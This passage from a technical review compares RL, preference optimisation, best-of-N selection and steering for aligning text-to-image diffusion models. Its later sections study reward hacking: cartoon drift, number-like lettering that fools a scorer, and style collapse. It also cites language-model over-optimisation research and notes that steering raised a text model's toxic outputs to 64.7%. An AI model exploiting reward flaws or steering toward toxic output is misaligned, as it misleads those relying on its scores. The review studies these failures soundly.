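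$$L = \beta L_{\text{signed}}+\beta(\beta-1)\,\mathbb{E}\|d(x_t^w)\|^2+\beta(\beta+1)\,\mathbb{E}\|d(x_t^l)\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

At $\beta=1$, FlowCPO's loss is the signed loss plus a penalty on changing the model's predictions for rejected images. The signed loss can decrease without limit as the error on rejected images grows, whereas FlowCPO's loss cannot go below zero. FlowCPO differs less from the actual Flow-DPO, which applies $-\log\sigma$ and so also has a loss that cannot go below zero. Flow-DPO's gradient on a pair also shrinks as the gap between the rejected and preferred errors widens.

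A lower bound on the loss also doesn't determine where the model ends up. In the earlier example with a good image at 1 and a bad one at −1, FlowCPO's minimum at $\beta=0.5$ starts at a velocity of −4. Once the moving average reaches −4, the minimum shifts to −8, and it keeps moving because the fixed pairs always push in the same direction. With fresh images, bad samples would become rarer and the push would weaken. On a fixed set, the drift has to be limited by stopping training, so keeping the best checkpoint matters. Han and colleagues themselves note that a non-negative loss does not guarantee stable training.

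### Classifier-free guidance as a confound

Classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the prompt's effect during sampling, also changes how these methods compare. A guidance scale of 1 means no guidance. The table shows the models trained on the set filtered by text accuracy.

| | GenEval, scale 1 | GenEval, scale 3 | GenEval, scale 4.5 | Text, scale 1 | Text, scale 3 | Text, scale 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
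| Original | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Best images only | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FlowCPO | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Without guidance, fine-tuning on the best images more than doubled the GenEval score, although nobody had selected those images for their objects, colours or positions. At a guidance scale of 4.5, the score rose by only 0.04.

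This is probably because Han and colleagues generated all the training images at a guidance scale of 4.5. Even a randomly chosen image from this set would teach the unguided model to imitate its own guided outputs. The gain at scale 1 therefore combines the effect of selection with the effect of copying guidance. Training on unselected images would separate the two, but the paper does not include such a run.

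Flow-DPO provides a partial check because guidance shaped both images in every pair, so the effect of guidance should mostly cancel out. On the set filtered by the mix of three scores, fine-tuning raised the unguided ImageReward from −0.58 to 0.57, while Flow-DPO raised it only to −0.46. With guidance at 4.5, Flow-DPO scored slightly higher, at 1.15 compared with 1.11 for fine-tuning. How the two methods compare therefore depends on whether they are tested with guidance.

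Fine-tuning on the GenEval set, which contains pictures of objects generated with guidance, did little to improve text rendering. Text accuracy without guidance rose only from 0.12 to 0.14.

A stricter test compares the tuned models with the original at 4.5, the setting that produced the training data. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 images raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.72 and, on the GenEval set, raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.75. The model probably learned only part of what selection offered, since for a prompt that succeeds 20% of the time, the best of 16 images is right 97% of the time.

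### What the rejected images add

On the measure used to build each set, the methods that used rejected images generally did better than fine-tuning once guidance was on.

| | GenEval after training on the GenEval set: scale 1 | Scale 3 | Scale 4.5 | ImageReward after training on the mixed set: scale 1 | Scale 3 | Scale 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.63 | −0.58 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
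| Best images only | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.46 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| FlowCPO | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

ImageReward is the better guide for the mixed set because Han and colleagues did not use it to choose the images.

The extra gain could come with losses in other abilities. Training on the mixed set with Flow-DPO lowered the GenEval score at a scale of 4.5 from 0.63 to 0.46, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.70 and FlowCPO raised it to 0.65. The paper's main results table does not show this drop because it takes each score from the model trained for that score.

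A separate test on the GenEval set varied only how the rejected images entered the loss. With $\beta=1$, giving them a tenth of the preferred images' weight raised GenEval at a scale of 3 from 0.72 to 0.77. The plain signed loss and FlowCPO's mirrored version did equally well at this weight. At full weight, the signed loss's GenEval score fell to 0.70 and its ImageReward dropped from 1.03 to −0.28, whereas the mirrored loss's GenEval score was 0.78. At ten times the weight, both diverged.

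FlowCPO's best result, 0.84, used full weight and $\beta=0.5$. Changing $\beta$ also changes how strongly the loss pulls the model towards the preferred images, and the test has no run with $\beta=0.5$ and preferred images alone. The gain clearly due to the rejected images is therefore closer to five points than to twelve. But both arms of the matched test used the same fixed images and a denoising loss, so it is cleaner evidence that rejected images help than DiffusionNFT's unreported collapse.

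With guidance at 4.5, all three methods reduced the variety of images for the same prompt. Flow-DPO reduced it least on every set, while fine-tuning and FlowCPO reduced it by similar amounts. Han and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a group contains. For eight guided images per GenEval prompt, the score fell from 1.65 to 1.45 with fine-tuning, 1.48 with FlowCPO and 1.56 with Flow-DPO. Guidance itself had a larger effect, lowering the original model's score from 2.16 to 1.65.

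#### When other models made the images

Han and colleagues also trained on about 10,000 public human-annotated pairs. The images in these pairs came from other models, including FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, both of which score higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and PickScore. The table gives results at a guidance scale of 4.5.

| | GenEval | Text | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
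|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| Preferred images only | 0.68 | 0.60 | 22.69 | 0.307 | 1.12 | 3.23 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.65 | 0.54 | 22.62 | 0.299 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| FlowCPO, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 22.36 | 0.294 | 1.02 | 3.22 |

Fine-tuning on the preferred images did best on every measure except GenEval, though its leads on text and UnifiedReward are within the variation between runs. FlowCPO's usual setting of $\beta=0.5$ did worse on all six measures than the version shown.

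This resembles the SD 1.5 result. When the images come from better models, imitation captures their overall quality, while contrast discards much of it. The model's own images offer no outside quality to copy, so the difference between good and bad ones becomes more valuable. The SDXL result shows the risk of imitating images that are worse than the model's own. A developer choosing between these methods should therefore consider the source of the images before the form of the loss.

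### How far these scores reach towards RL

*FlowCPO* includes no policy-gradient run. Flow-GRPO's published scores on the same base model are much higher than those of offline fine-tuning, both on GenEval (0.95 versus 0.75) and on text rendering (0.92 versus 0.72). But Flow-GRPO trained for thousands of steps on newly generated images, while each offline model was trained on at most 32,000 examples. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with offline versions of fine-tuning and DPO, and both scored lower, but they reported little tuning.

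Generating a fixed set of images offline could take as much compute as generating Flow-GRPO's images during training. Sixteen images for each of 50,000 GenEval prompts make 800,000 images, which take 32 million denoising steps at 40 steps each. By the earlier estimate, Flow-GRPO's GenEval run used between about 3.2 and 6.5 million images at 10 steps each, or roughly 32 to 65 million steps. Training offline still saves compute in the training passes, and several runs can share one set of images.

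Han and colleagues report using about 288 A100 GPU-hours for all their experiments. That seems too little to include generating the roughly 1.5 million images in their three sets, so it is not fair to compare this figure with the GPU-hours of an RL run that generates its own data.

Other papers compare offline and RL models trained on different data. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) compares public Diffusion-DPO models, trained on more than 800,000 human-labelled pairs, with DDPO, trained on 4,000 prompts with PickScore as the reward. The paper calls this fair because the underlying human choices are similar. But DDPO learns from those choices only through PickScore, and it trains on its own images, while Diffusion-DPO trains on images from other models. For SD 1.5 and SDXL, that difference in image source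 was enough to reverse the ranking of two methods trained on the same pairs.

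## Generating several images and keeping the best

Best-of-N needs no training, only a picker, which is the reward model or another scorer that chooses which image to show. The benefit of RL can then be expressed as the number of images the untuned model must generate for the picked one to match a single image from the tuned model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calls this number the exchange rate and measures it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public Flow-GRPO model trained on the GenEval reward.

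### The exchange rate

Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 combined objects that the reward's detector can recognise in harder ways, such as five of one object or three objects in three colours. The other 140 used everyday objects that the detector can't recognise. Both models used 40 denoising steps, so each image took the same compute. The untuned model used the guidance scale that worked best for best-of-16 on a separate set of prompts.

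An image counted as correct only if both a vision-language model and an object detector accepted it. The main picker, a different vision-language model, answered one yes/no question about each image.

The results average over every possible group of N images instead of relying on one random group. If a prompt has $c$ correct images among the $n$ that the model drew, a perfect picker succeeds with probability

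$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

With 4 correct images out of 32, for example, the best of eight is correct 70% of the time. With none, it never is.

A single image from the tuned model was correct for 68.0% of prompts, compared with 41.2% for the untuned model. With a perfect picker, the untuned model needed 7.5 images per prompt to match one image from the tuned model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The corresponding number was 5.2 for a public DiffusionNFT model and 6.4 for FLUX.1 Dev with a public Flow-GRPO adapter.

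But a perfect picker has to know the judges' verdicts in advance. The pickers that a developer could actually use did much worse.

| What the user sees | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One untuned image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 untuned, chosen by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16 untuned, chosen by CLIP score | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 untuned, chosen by the vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Best of 16 untuned, perfect picker | 75.6% |
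| One tuned image | 68.0% |

Doubling the number of images per prompt from 16 to 32 raised the vision-language picker's result only to 60.3%. On the prompts that the GenEval reward could score, it was a worse picker than the vision-language model (43.2% against 46.0%). So for many prompts the untuned model generated a correct image but the picker did not select it.

Text in images is an exception, because a text-recognition program can choose well among images by comparing the text in each with the requested words. With that program choosing, the untuned model matched a Flow-GRPO model trained on text rendering at 5.6 images per prompt, although the vision-language judge was the only check on this result.

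### Most of the gap comes from prompts about position

In the main comparison, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker scored 9.6 points below one tuned image with the detector as judge, but 2.0 points above it with the vision-language judge. The 2.0-point lead is small enough to be chance. The detector missed more of the untuned model's correct images, while the vision-language judge accepted more of the picker's mistakes.

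Bhatnagar therefore had people label the images without knowing which model had made them. The next table shows, in percentage points, the untuned model's share of correct images minus the tuned model's share when it generates only one image.

| Who chose the untuned image | N | All prompts | No position (319 prompts) | Position (79 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
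| Vision-language model, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger vision-language model | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| The two automatic judges | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person looking through the images | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

On position prompts, which specify an arrangement such as one object to the left of another, one tuned image did far better than the untuned model in every comparison. The tuned image was correct for 92.4% of these prompts, while a person looking through eight untuned images found a correct one for only 51.9%. On other prompts, the untuned model did as well or better. A person who looked through three untuned images found a correct one about as often as one tuned image was correct.

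A single exchange rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. About 20% of Bhatnagar's prompts specified a position, close to GenEval's 18%. Based on the first two checks, best-of-16 would tie with one image from the tuned model if only about 4% to 6% of prompts specified a position.

The rows are not independent, since they share prompts and stored images, and two people made nearly all the labels. The last row may favour the untuned model, because one person judged its images for a prompt one after another. On the other hand, the prompts use the wording of GenEval's templates, which Flow-GRPO trained on. The split by position is too large for these problems to explain, but the split may not hold for ordinary user requests.

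### Why best-of-N is a reference and not a ceiling

Best-of-N can only choose among images the untuned model already generates, whereas training on some prompts can make once-rare images common for other prompts. For example, only the tuned model solved the position prompts that Zhang and Liu tested.

Bhatnagar searched further by drawing 128 images from each model for the hardest prompts. The tuned model solved 20 prompts that the untuned model did not, and the reverse was true of 3. The untuned model then made 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 and solved ten. Eight of the remaining ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Unless the judges overlooked correct images, 1,024 failures on a prompt suggest a success rate below about 0.3%, though not necessarily zero.

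In theory, RL and selection are closer than this, because soft best-of-N, the version with a random choice weighted by reward, approaches the KL-regularised optimum as N grows. For rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, Jiao and colleagues bound the relative error by a constant times

$$e^{r_{\max}/\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}} .$$

To keep this bound small, N must grow like $e^{2r_{\max}/\alpha}$. With $r_{\max}=1$, halving $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the required N by about 55, ignoring the logarithm. The bound is pessimistic, but best-of-N still falls short of the optimum at practical values of N. For the wolf prompt with a 10% success rate and $\alpha=0.25$, the optimum succeeds 86% of the time, soft best-of-16 about 70% and ordinary best-of-16 about 81%.

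The proof equates selection with the ideal solution for an accurate reward, which may differ from the model that training produces. For a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt. Bhatnagar's tuned model raised the odds about sixfold on average, but the factor varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation. The gain was larger where the untuned model was weaker. Some variation would arise even if training reached the ideal solution, because the GenEval reward gives partial credit and differs from the judges' assessments. Still, one would expect this pattern if what the model learns on some prompts carries over to others.

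### X-Omni and exact token likelihoods

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for RL in *X-Omni*. They used RL to train an autoregressive model, which generates an image one token at a time. They report that its reward quickly passed the best-of-N result of the same model with only supervised fine-tuning.

X-Omni builds on a language model with 7 billion parameters. It chooses each image token from a vocabulary of 16,384, and a separate diffusion model turns the tokens into pixels. The log-probability of a token sequence $o$ for prompt $c$ is simply a sum:

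$$\log p_\theta(o\mid c)=\sum_i \log p_\theta(o_i\mid c,\,o_1,\dots,o_{i-1}).$$

The network outputs each token's probability directly, so GRPO can use the exact probability of the whole sequence. Simpler training methods also benefit, because the ordinary training loss for tokens is the exact negative log-likelihood rather than a bound. Fine-tuning on fresh accepted samples therefore matches a policy gradient exactly. These results are exact only for the tokens, because the diffusion model that draws the pixels adds its own randomness.

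Best-of-N needs only finished images and their scores. Exact likelihoods may make RL easier on models that provide them, but they don't change what selection can do.

Geng and colleagues ran GRPO for 200 steps with 16 images per prompt. The reward combined HPS v2, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model's judgement of how well the image matched the prompt, and the accuracy of any text in the image. Their discussion of the best-of-N comparison gives neither N nor the scores, so the size of RL's advantage is unclear. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of four images averages 1.0 standard deviation above the mean and the best of 64 averages 2.3, so RL would need a much smaller improvement to beat the best of four. The final model scored 0.83 on GenEval with rewritten prompts, but the paper gives no best-of-N score on that benchmark.

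Geng and colleagues contrast their result with language models, where RL often struggles to beat best-of-N from a supervised model, and suggest two reasons. The first is that supervised training fits the token model and the diffusion decoder separately, while RL scores the images they produce together. Best-of-N can reject a token sequence that the decoder renders badly, but it can't make the token model produce fewer of them. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on X-Omni's two-part design and wouldn't apply to an ordinary diffusion model. The second is that an image's many local regions give RL rich information to learn from. They test neither explanation.

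### Selecting during denoising

Plain best-of-N finishes every image before rejecting any, though much of the outcome is determined earlier. On 33 prompts where RL helped a lot, Bhatnagar used the tuned model for only the first 8 of 40 steps and the untuned model for the rest, and 89% of RL's gain remained. A sampler that detected bad layouts at that stage could use the remaining steps on better ones.

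Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, propose a method of this kind, called Feynman-Kac steering:

1. The sampler starts $k$ images from different noise.
2. At chosen steps, the network estimates the finished picture behind each noisy image, and the reward model scores the estimate.
3. The sampler draws $k$ replacements from the group, with chances in proportion to a weight based on the scores. It copies promising images and drops poor ones.
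4. Denoising continues, and the random noise in each step makes the copies diverge.

The weights along a path must multiply to $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$. One valid choice is $e^{\lambda(r_{\text{now}}-r_{\text{before}})}$, where $r_{\text{now}}$ and $r_{\text{before}}$ are the scores of the current and previous estimates and the score before the first estimate counts as zero. The intermediate scores then cancel in the product. With very large $k$, the finished images follow the KL-regularised optimum at $\alpha=1/\lambda$.

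Suppose the first estimates for "Four wolves in the park" show four, three, three and one wolves, with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. With $\lambda=4$, their chances of being drawn are 56%, 21%, 21% and 3%. On average, the next group contains about two copies of the image with four wolves, and the image with one wolf usually disappears. A flow model with a deterministic sampler would turn both copies into the same picture, so it needs a random sampler such as Flow-GRPO's.

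Singhal and colleagues report that, on GenEval, steering with only two images at a time beat versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO and DDPO. With three images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 used less computation than a fine-tuned SDXL and still beat it, although SDXL has about three times as many parameters. This is not a matched comparison with RL, because the steering used ImageReward, whereas Diffusion-DPO learned from human choices between images, and neither kind of fine-tuned model was trained on GenEval's reward, unlike Flow-GRPO.

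Steering can also find outputs that plain selection rarely would. To test control over rare attributes, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic outputs. Steering with eight samples at a time raised the rate of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%, while eight independent samples would include a toxic one at most 2.4% of the time. The effect of selecting repeatedly during generation compounds, much as it does over repeated rounds of best-of-4 in training.

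For images, though, better search helps little if the scorer doesn't rank the right picture highest. Bhatnagar tried two searches that used as much compute as best-of-16. One screened 32 early previews, and the other explored starting noise near that of the best image so far. Each added only 1.8 points. Stopping weak candidates early saved computation, but no setting matched the tuned model.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, apply rejection sampling at every denoising step. They estimate the value of a noisy image,

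$$v_t(x_t)=\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\mid x_t\big],$$

and accept a proposed next step with probability $e^{v_t(x_t)-B}$. If $B$ is an upper limit on all values and the estimates are exact, the finished samples follow the optimum exactly. But suppose $B$ is 4 and every proposal available from the current image has a value near 1. The sampler then rejects about 19 of every 20, although none of the alternatives is better.

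The method from Madhow and colleagues learns a separate limit for each noisy image. With a limit of 1.5 in this example, the sampler accepts 61% of proposals. Values above the learned limit introduce some error, and a setting controls the trade-off between this error and speed. The method needed about a seventh as many model calls as best-of-N in a two-dimensional test, and 20% to 40% fewer with a diffusion language model. They list no experiments on an image generator.

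### Selecting from the tuned model

Selection also helps after RL. When Bhatnagar used the vision-language picker to choose the best of 16 images from the tuned model, the share of correct images rose from 68.0% to 77.8%. The untuned model gained more, 17.5 points, but it started with more failures, and selection eliminated about 30% of failures in both models.

This is a little surprising, because the tuned model's images for a prompt are more alike. By Bhatnagar's measure of variety, 32 of its images count as 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the untuned model. The tuned model led by 26.8 points with one image each, and still led by 11.8 when a perfect picker chose from 32 each. Singhal and colleagues also found that steering improved models that were already fine-tuned.

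### When training pays for itself

RL costs a lot once, while best-of-N costs more on every request. If training generates $R$ images, and each request would otherwise need $N-1$ extra images, the two costs are equal after

$$M=\frac{R}{N-1}$$

requests. A run of 1,000,000 images therefore pays for itself after about 143,000 requests if the alternative is best-of-8.

This ignores the compute used for scoring and for the training passes. Bhatnagar instead counted GPU time. An image took 1.75 seconds on an A100, and the picker added 0.04 seconds. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code puts its GenEval training at about 2,000 GPU-hours, enough to generate about 4.1 million images at that speed. By the earlier estimate, the run's own images took as much compute as 0.8 to 1.6 million images at 40 steps, so generation was probably less than half of the total compute. A newer RL method reportedly reached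 0.95 on GenEval in about 90 hours on faster H100 GPUs, which Bhatnagar generously counts as 270 A100 hours.

| Alternative to RL | Requests to repay 1,000,000 images | Requests to repay 2,000 GPU-hours | Requests to repay 270 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 1,000,000 | 3,920,000 | 529,000 |
| Best of 4 | 333,000 | 1,330,000 | 179,000 |
| Best of 8 | 143,000 | 571,000 | 77,000 |
| Best of 16 | 67,000 | 267,000 | 36,000 |
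| Best of 32 | 32,000 | 129,000 | 17,000 |

Which row of the table applies depends on how many images selection needs to match the tuned model. If users look through the images themselves and rarely specify positions, three or four may be enough, and the original Flow-GRPO run would need more than a million requests to break even. If many requests specify positions, even 32 images don't match the tuned model's quality, so the table understates the case for training. The figures also assume a single training run, so a developer who needs five runs to find settings that work has to multiply the figures by five.

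## Whether higher reward scores mean images people prefer

Most of the comparisons so far, including those by Black and colleagues, Anil and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, rank methods by the same reward used to train them. Such a ranking shows which method makes better images only if the reward model stays accurate on the winning method's images. DPOK was an exception because it used human raters.

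### Why the stronger optimiser has an advantage

Suppose one in every 1,000 images from the original model has a flaw that people dislike, such as garish colours, but the reward model scores these flawed images above all the others. A developer repeats best-of-4 selection, and the model learns each round's selected images perfectly.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Same as one round of | Images with the flaw |
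|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1% |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 6% |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 23% |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 64% |
| 6 | best-of-4,096 | 98% |

The average reward rises in every round. People would probably like the results more for the first few rounds, while the ordinary images improve, and then much less. If one method gets as far as round three and another as far as round six, the second earns a higher reward, but people would prefer the first method's images. They would prefer the weaker method only because it rarely produces images that exploit the flaw in the reward.

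The example uses selection, but a policy gradient would also raise the probability of the flawed images once it had sampled a few. Selecting by rank limits the damage in a single round, but this protection disappears with enough rounds or a large enough N.

Researchers first measured this rise and fall carefully in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and tracked the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the original model, the gold score roughly followed

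$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d),$$

where the constants depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps going up.

With made-up constants $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gold score would be 0.90 for best-of-16, peak at 1.0 at a KL of 4 (about best-of-150), and fall to 0.81 for best-of-10,000. Best-of-n passes the peak only at large $n$ because its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. In the experiments, RL reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL does not mean that two methods have optimised equally hard.

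None of the image comparisons discussed so far plots such a curve for both selection and RL. Their evidence consists of examples of what a model learned to draw, scores from other reward models, and measures of variety.

### How DDPO raised its scores

When Black and colleagues trained on the aesthetic reward, DDPO turned a model that produced natural-looking animals into one that produced artistic drawings, probably because the images people rated highest in the reward model's training data were mostly artwork. Some users may prefer the drawings, but a user who wants a photograph of a wolf is worse off, even though the change raises the aesthetic score.

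The same drift appeared with the reward based on a vision-language model's descriptions. Nearly all the images became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess may mostly be cartoons in the original training data, in which case images with the right content would tend to have that style too. They also suggest that the vision-language model may recognise simple drawings more easily, in which case training exploited a weakness in how the images were scored.

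Their appendix on over-optimisation describes plainer failures. Training for large files eventually produced noise with no recognisable content. When prompts specified a number of animals, the model learned to draw lettering that loosely resembled the number, and the vision-language model accepted it. Black and colleagues generated the paper's sample images with the last version of each model before it got worse, which they picked by eye. They left a proper study of the problem to future work.

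This reward is also noisy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, tested it on 768 pairs of images that differed only in the last of 20 denoising steps. The images in each pair looked the same, but many pairs differed in score by more than 0.01, while fine-tuning raised the average score by only 0.01 to 0.03. These errors mostly cancel out in an average over many images. They matter more for best-of-N, which keeps the top-scoring image of each group and so tends to keep images whose scores are too high by chance.

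### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the training reward can miss serious damage to the images. They trained Flow-GRPO on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty, and scored the results on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts. DeQA in the table is a model that rates distortion and other low-level flaws.

| Model | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
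|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval reward, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval reward, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text reward, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore reward, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
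| PickScore reward, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

On the GenEval task, the models trained with and without the penalty both score 0.95. Training without the penalty lowered all five other scores below the original model's, while training with it raised the three preference scores and slightly lowered the two quality scores. The pattern is the same on the text task, where the worse model, trained without the penalty, gets a slightly higher training reward.

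The gain in composition seems real, because the model trained on GenEval with the penalty also improved on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships. Its score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 on two-dimensional positions and from 0.593 to 0.675 on counting. Of the seven categories, only texture got worse, from 0.734 to 0.724.

Without the penalty, the images from the PickScore runs converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues show this collapse in sample images but do not measure it. The scores in the table don't capture it because each is computed on one image at a time, so a model that always draws the same attractive picture can score very well. All five scores rose slightly or well above the original model's with or without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly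 to overlap between PickScore and the other scorers.

These tests cover only Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues report no such scores for best-image fine-tuning, RWR or DPO, so the "large margin" by which Flow-GRPO beat them was measured only on the training reward. The baselines may have harmed image quality less than Flow-GRPO because they changed the model less, or more because they had no comparable penalty.

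### How much variety RL removes

Hu and colleagues did measure variety, with the inception score:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is a classifier's distribution over labels for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of those distributions over all the images. The score is 1 if every image gets the same distribution, and 2 if the classifier is certain that half the images are wolves and the other half are dogs. The usual classifier can assign only the categories of one image collection, so Hu and colleagues instead used the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

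Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on three kinds of prompt, with the CLIP score as the reward. The table gives inception scores after 25,600 scored images.

| | Animals doing activities | Coloured fruit and vegetables | Objects in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.318 | 1.413 | 1.358 |
| DDPO | 1.289 | 1.332 | 1.327 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 1.313 | 1.358 | 1.335 |

DDPO lowered the score on all three. The drop from 1.318 to 1.289 looks small, and the average KL inside the exponential fell by about 8%. But Hu and colleagues report that all of DDPO's images for these prompts had become cartoons. The score can fail to reflect this change because the classifier gives different animals different labels whatever the style. It also rises when the classifier becomes more confident, so it doesn't measure variety alone.

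B²-DiffuRL, their own method, changes how RL assigns credit. It runs the first denoising steps once, generates three images from the same partly denoised image, and trains on the best and worst of them. The three images already share most of their style, so differences in their rewards reflect details more than style. Training starts with the later denoising steps and gradually extends to the earlier ones.

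On new prompts about animals, B²-DiffuRL also raised the CLIP score from 0.352 to 0.375, while DDPO raised it to 0.370. Eighty human raters thought B²-DiffuRL's images matched the prompt better, but they did not rate quality or variety. A method can therefore keep some of the variety that DDPO loses without giving up reward.

This experiment didn't include a selection method, so it doesn't show whether selection would have kept more variety. Other results don't settle the question either. When Han and colleagues trained on fixed sets of images, fine-tuning on the best ones reduced variety more than Flow-DPO did.

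### Search followed by supervised training

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, compare RL with a method closer to repeated selection. Their method, DAV, alternates between two stages:

1. The current model generates images with a search much like Feynman-Kac steering, except that the sampler chooses among several candidates for each image's next step.
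2. The model trains to make the selected denoising steps more probable.

DAV uses fresh samples and exact step-by-step likelihoods, but its update never pushes the model away from bad images. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for diverging from the original model.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 40 animal prompts and the aesthetic reward, with three runs per method. Variety in the table is the average LPIPS distance between images, which measures how much their internal features in a neural network differ. TDPO is an RL method designed to limit over-optimisation, and DAS searches during generation without training the model.

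| Method | Aesthetic score (training reward) | Variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV with search during use | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL with search during use | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

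Ranking methods by training reward alone can hide differences in variety and in other reward scores. DAV-KL and DDPO are within 0.16 points of each other on the aesthetic score, which was the training reward, but DAV-KL kept more variety and had a much higher ImageReward. DRaFT and DAS have the same aesthetic score, but DAS kept all the original variety while DRaFT lost much of it.

The ImageReward gap between DDPO and DAV-KL is less certain than it looks, because DDPO's score has a standard deviation of 1.01 over the three runs. The comparison also favours DAV because its search can follow the gradient of the aesthetic reward, while DDPO receives only the score. DRaFT also has the gradient, so comparing DAV with DRaFT is fairer in that respect.

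The last two rows show that further selection can raise the aesthetic score, which is the reward, with almost no change in ImageReward. Adding search to the trained DAV-KL model raised the aesthetic score by another 1.67 points but ImageReward by only 0.01. Adding it to DAV raised the aesthetic score by 1.14 points and slightly lowered ImageReward.

Lee and colleagues credit DAV's forward KL loss, which penalises missing variety, for the variety that DAV keeps. The loss may help, but DAV still lost variety, while DAS, which involves no training, did not. The paper also reports gains in "naturalness", but these are not evidence about images because they come from a separate experiment on DNA sequences, where naturalness means that short stretches of DNA occur about as often as in highly active natural sequences.

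The main experiments include no ordinary supervised baseline. The closest substitutes are two reduced versions of DAV. One always searches with the original model, which makes it close to one-round selection, and the other replaces the search with reward weighting. Neither raised the aesthetic score, which fits other evidence that fresh samples help, although Lee and colleagues report no variety or ImageReward figures for these versions in that test.

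### Whether safeguards are enough

A defender of RL can argue that these failures come from careless training, and that a KL penalty, early stopping or a mix of rewards would prevent most of them. The Flow-GRPO results largely support this for the KL penalty, which lowered scores on the GenEval and text tasks by at most 0.01 and prevented the large drops in the other scores. However, the penalty slowed training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

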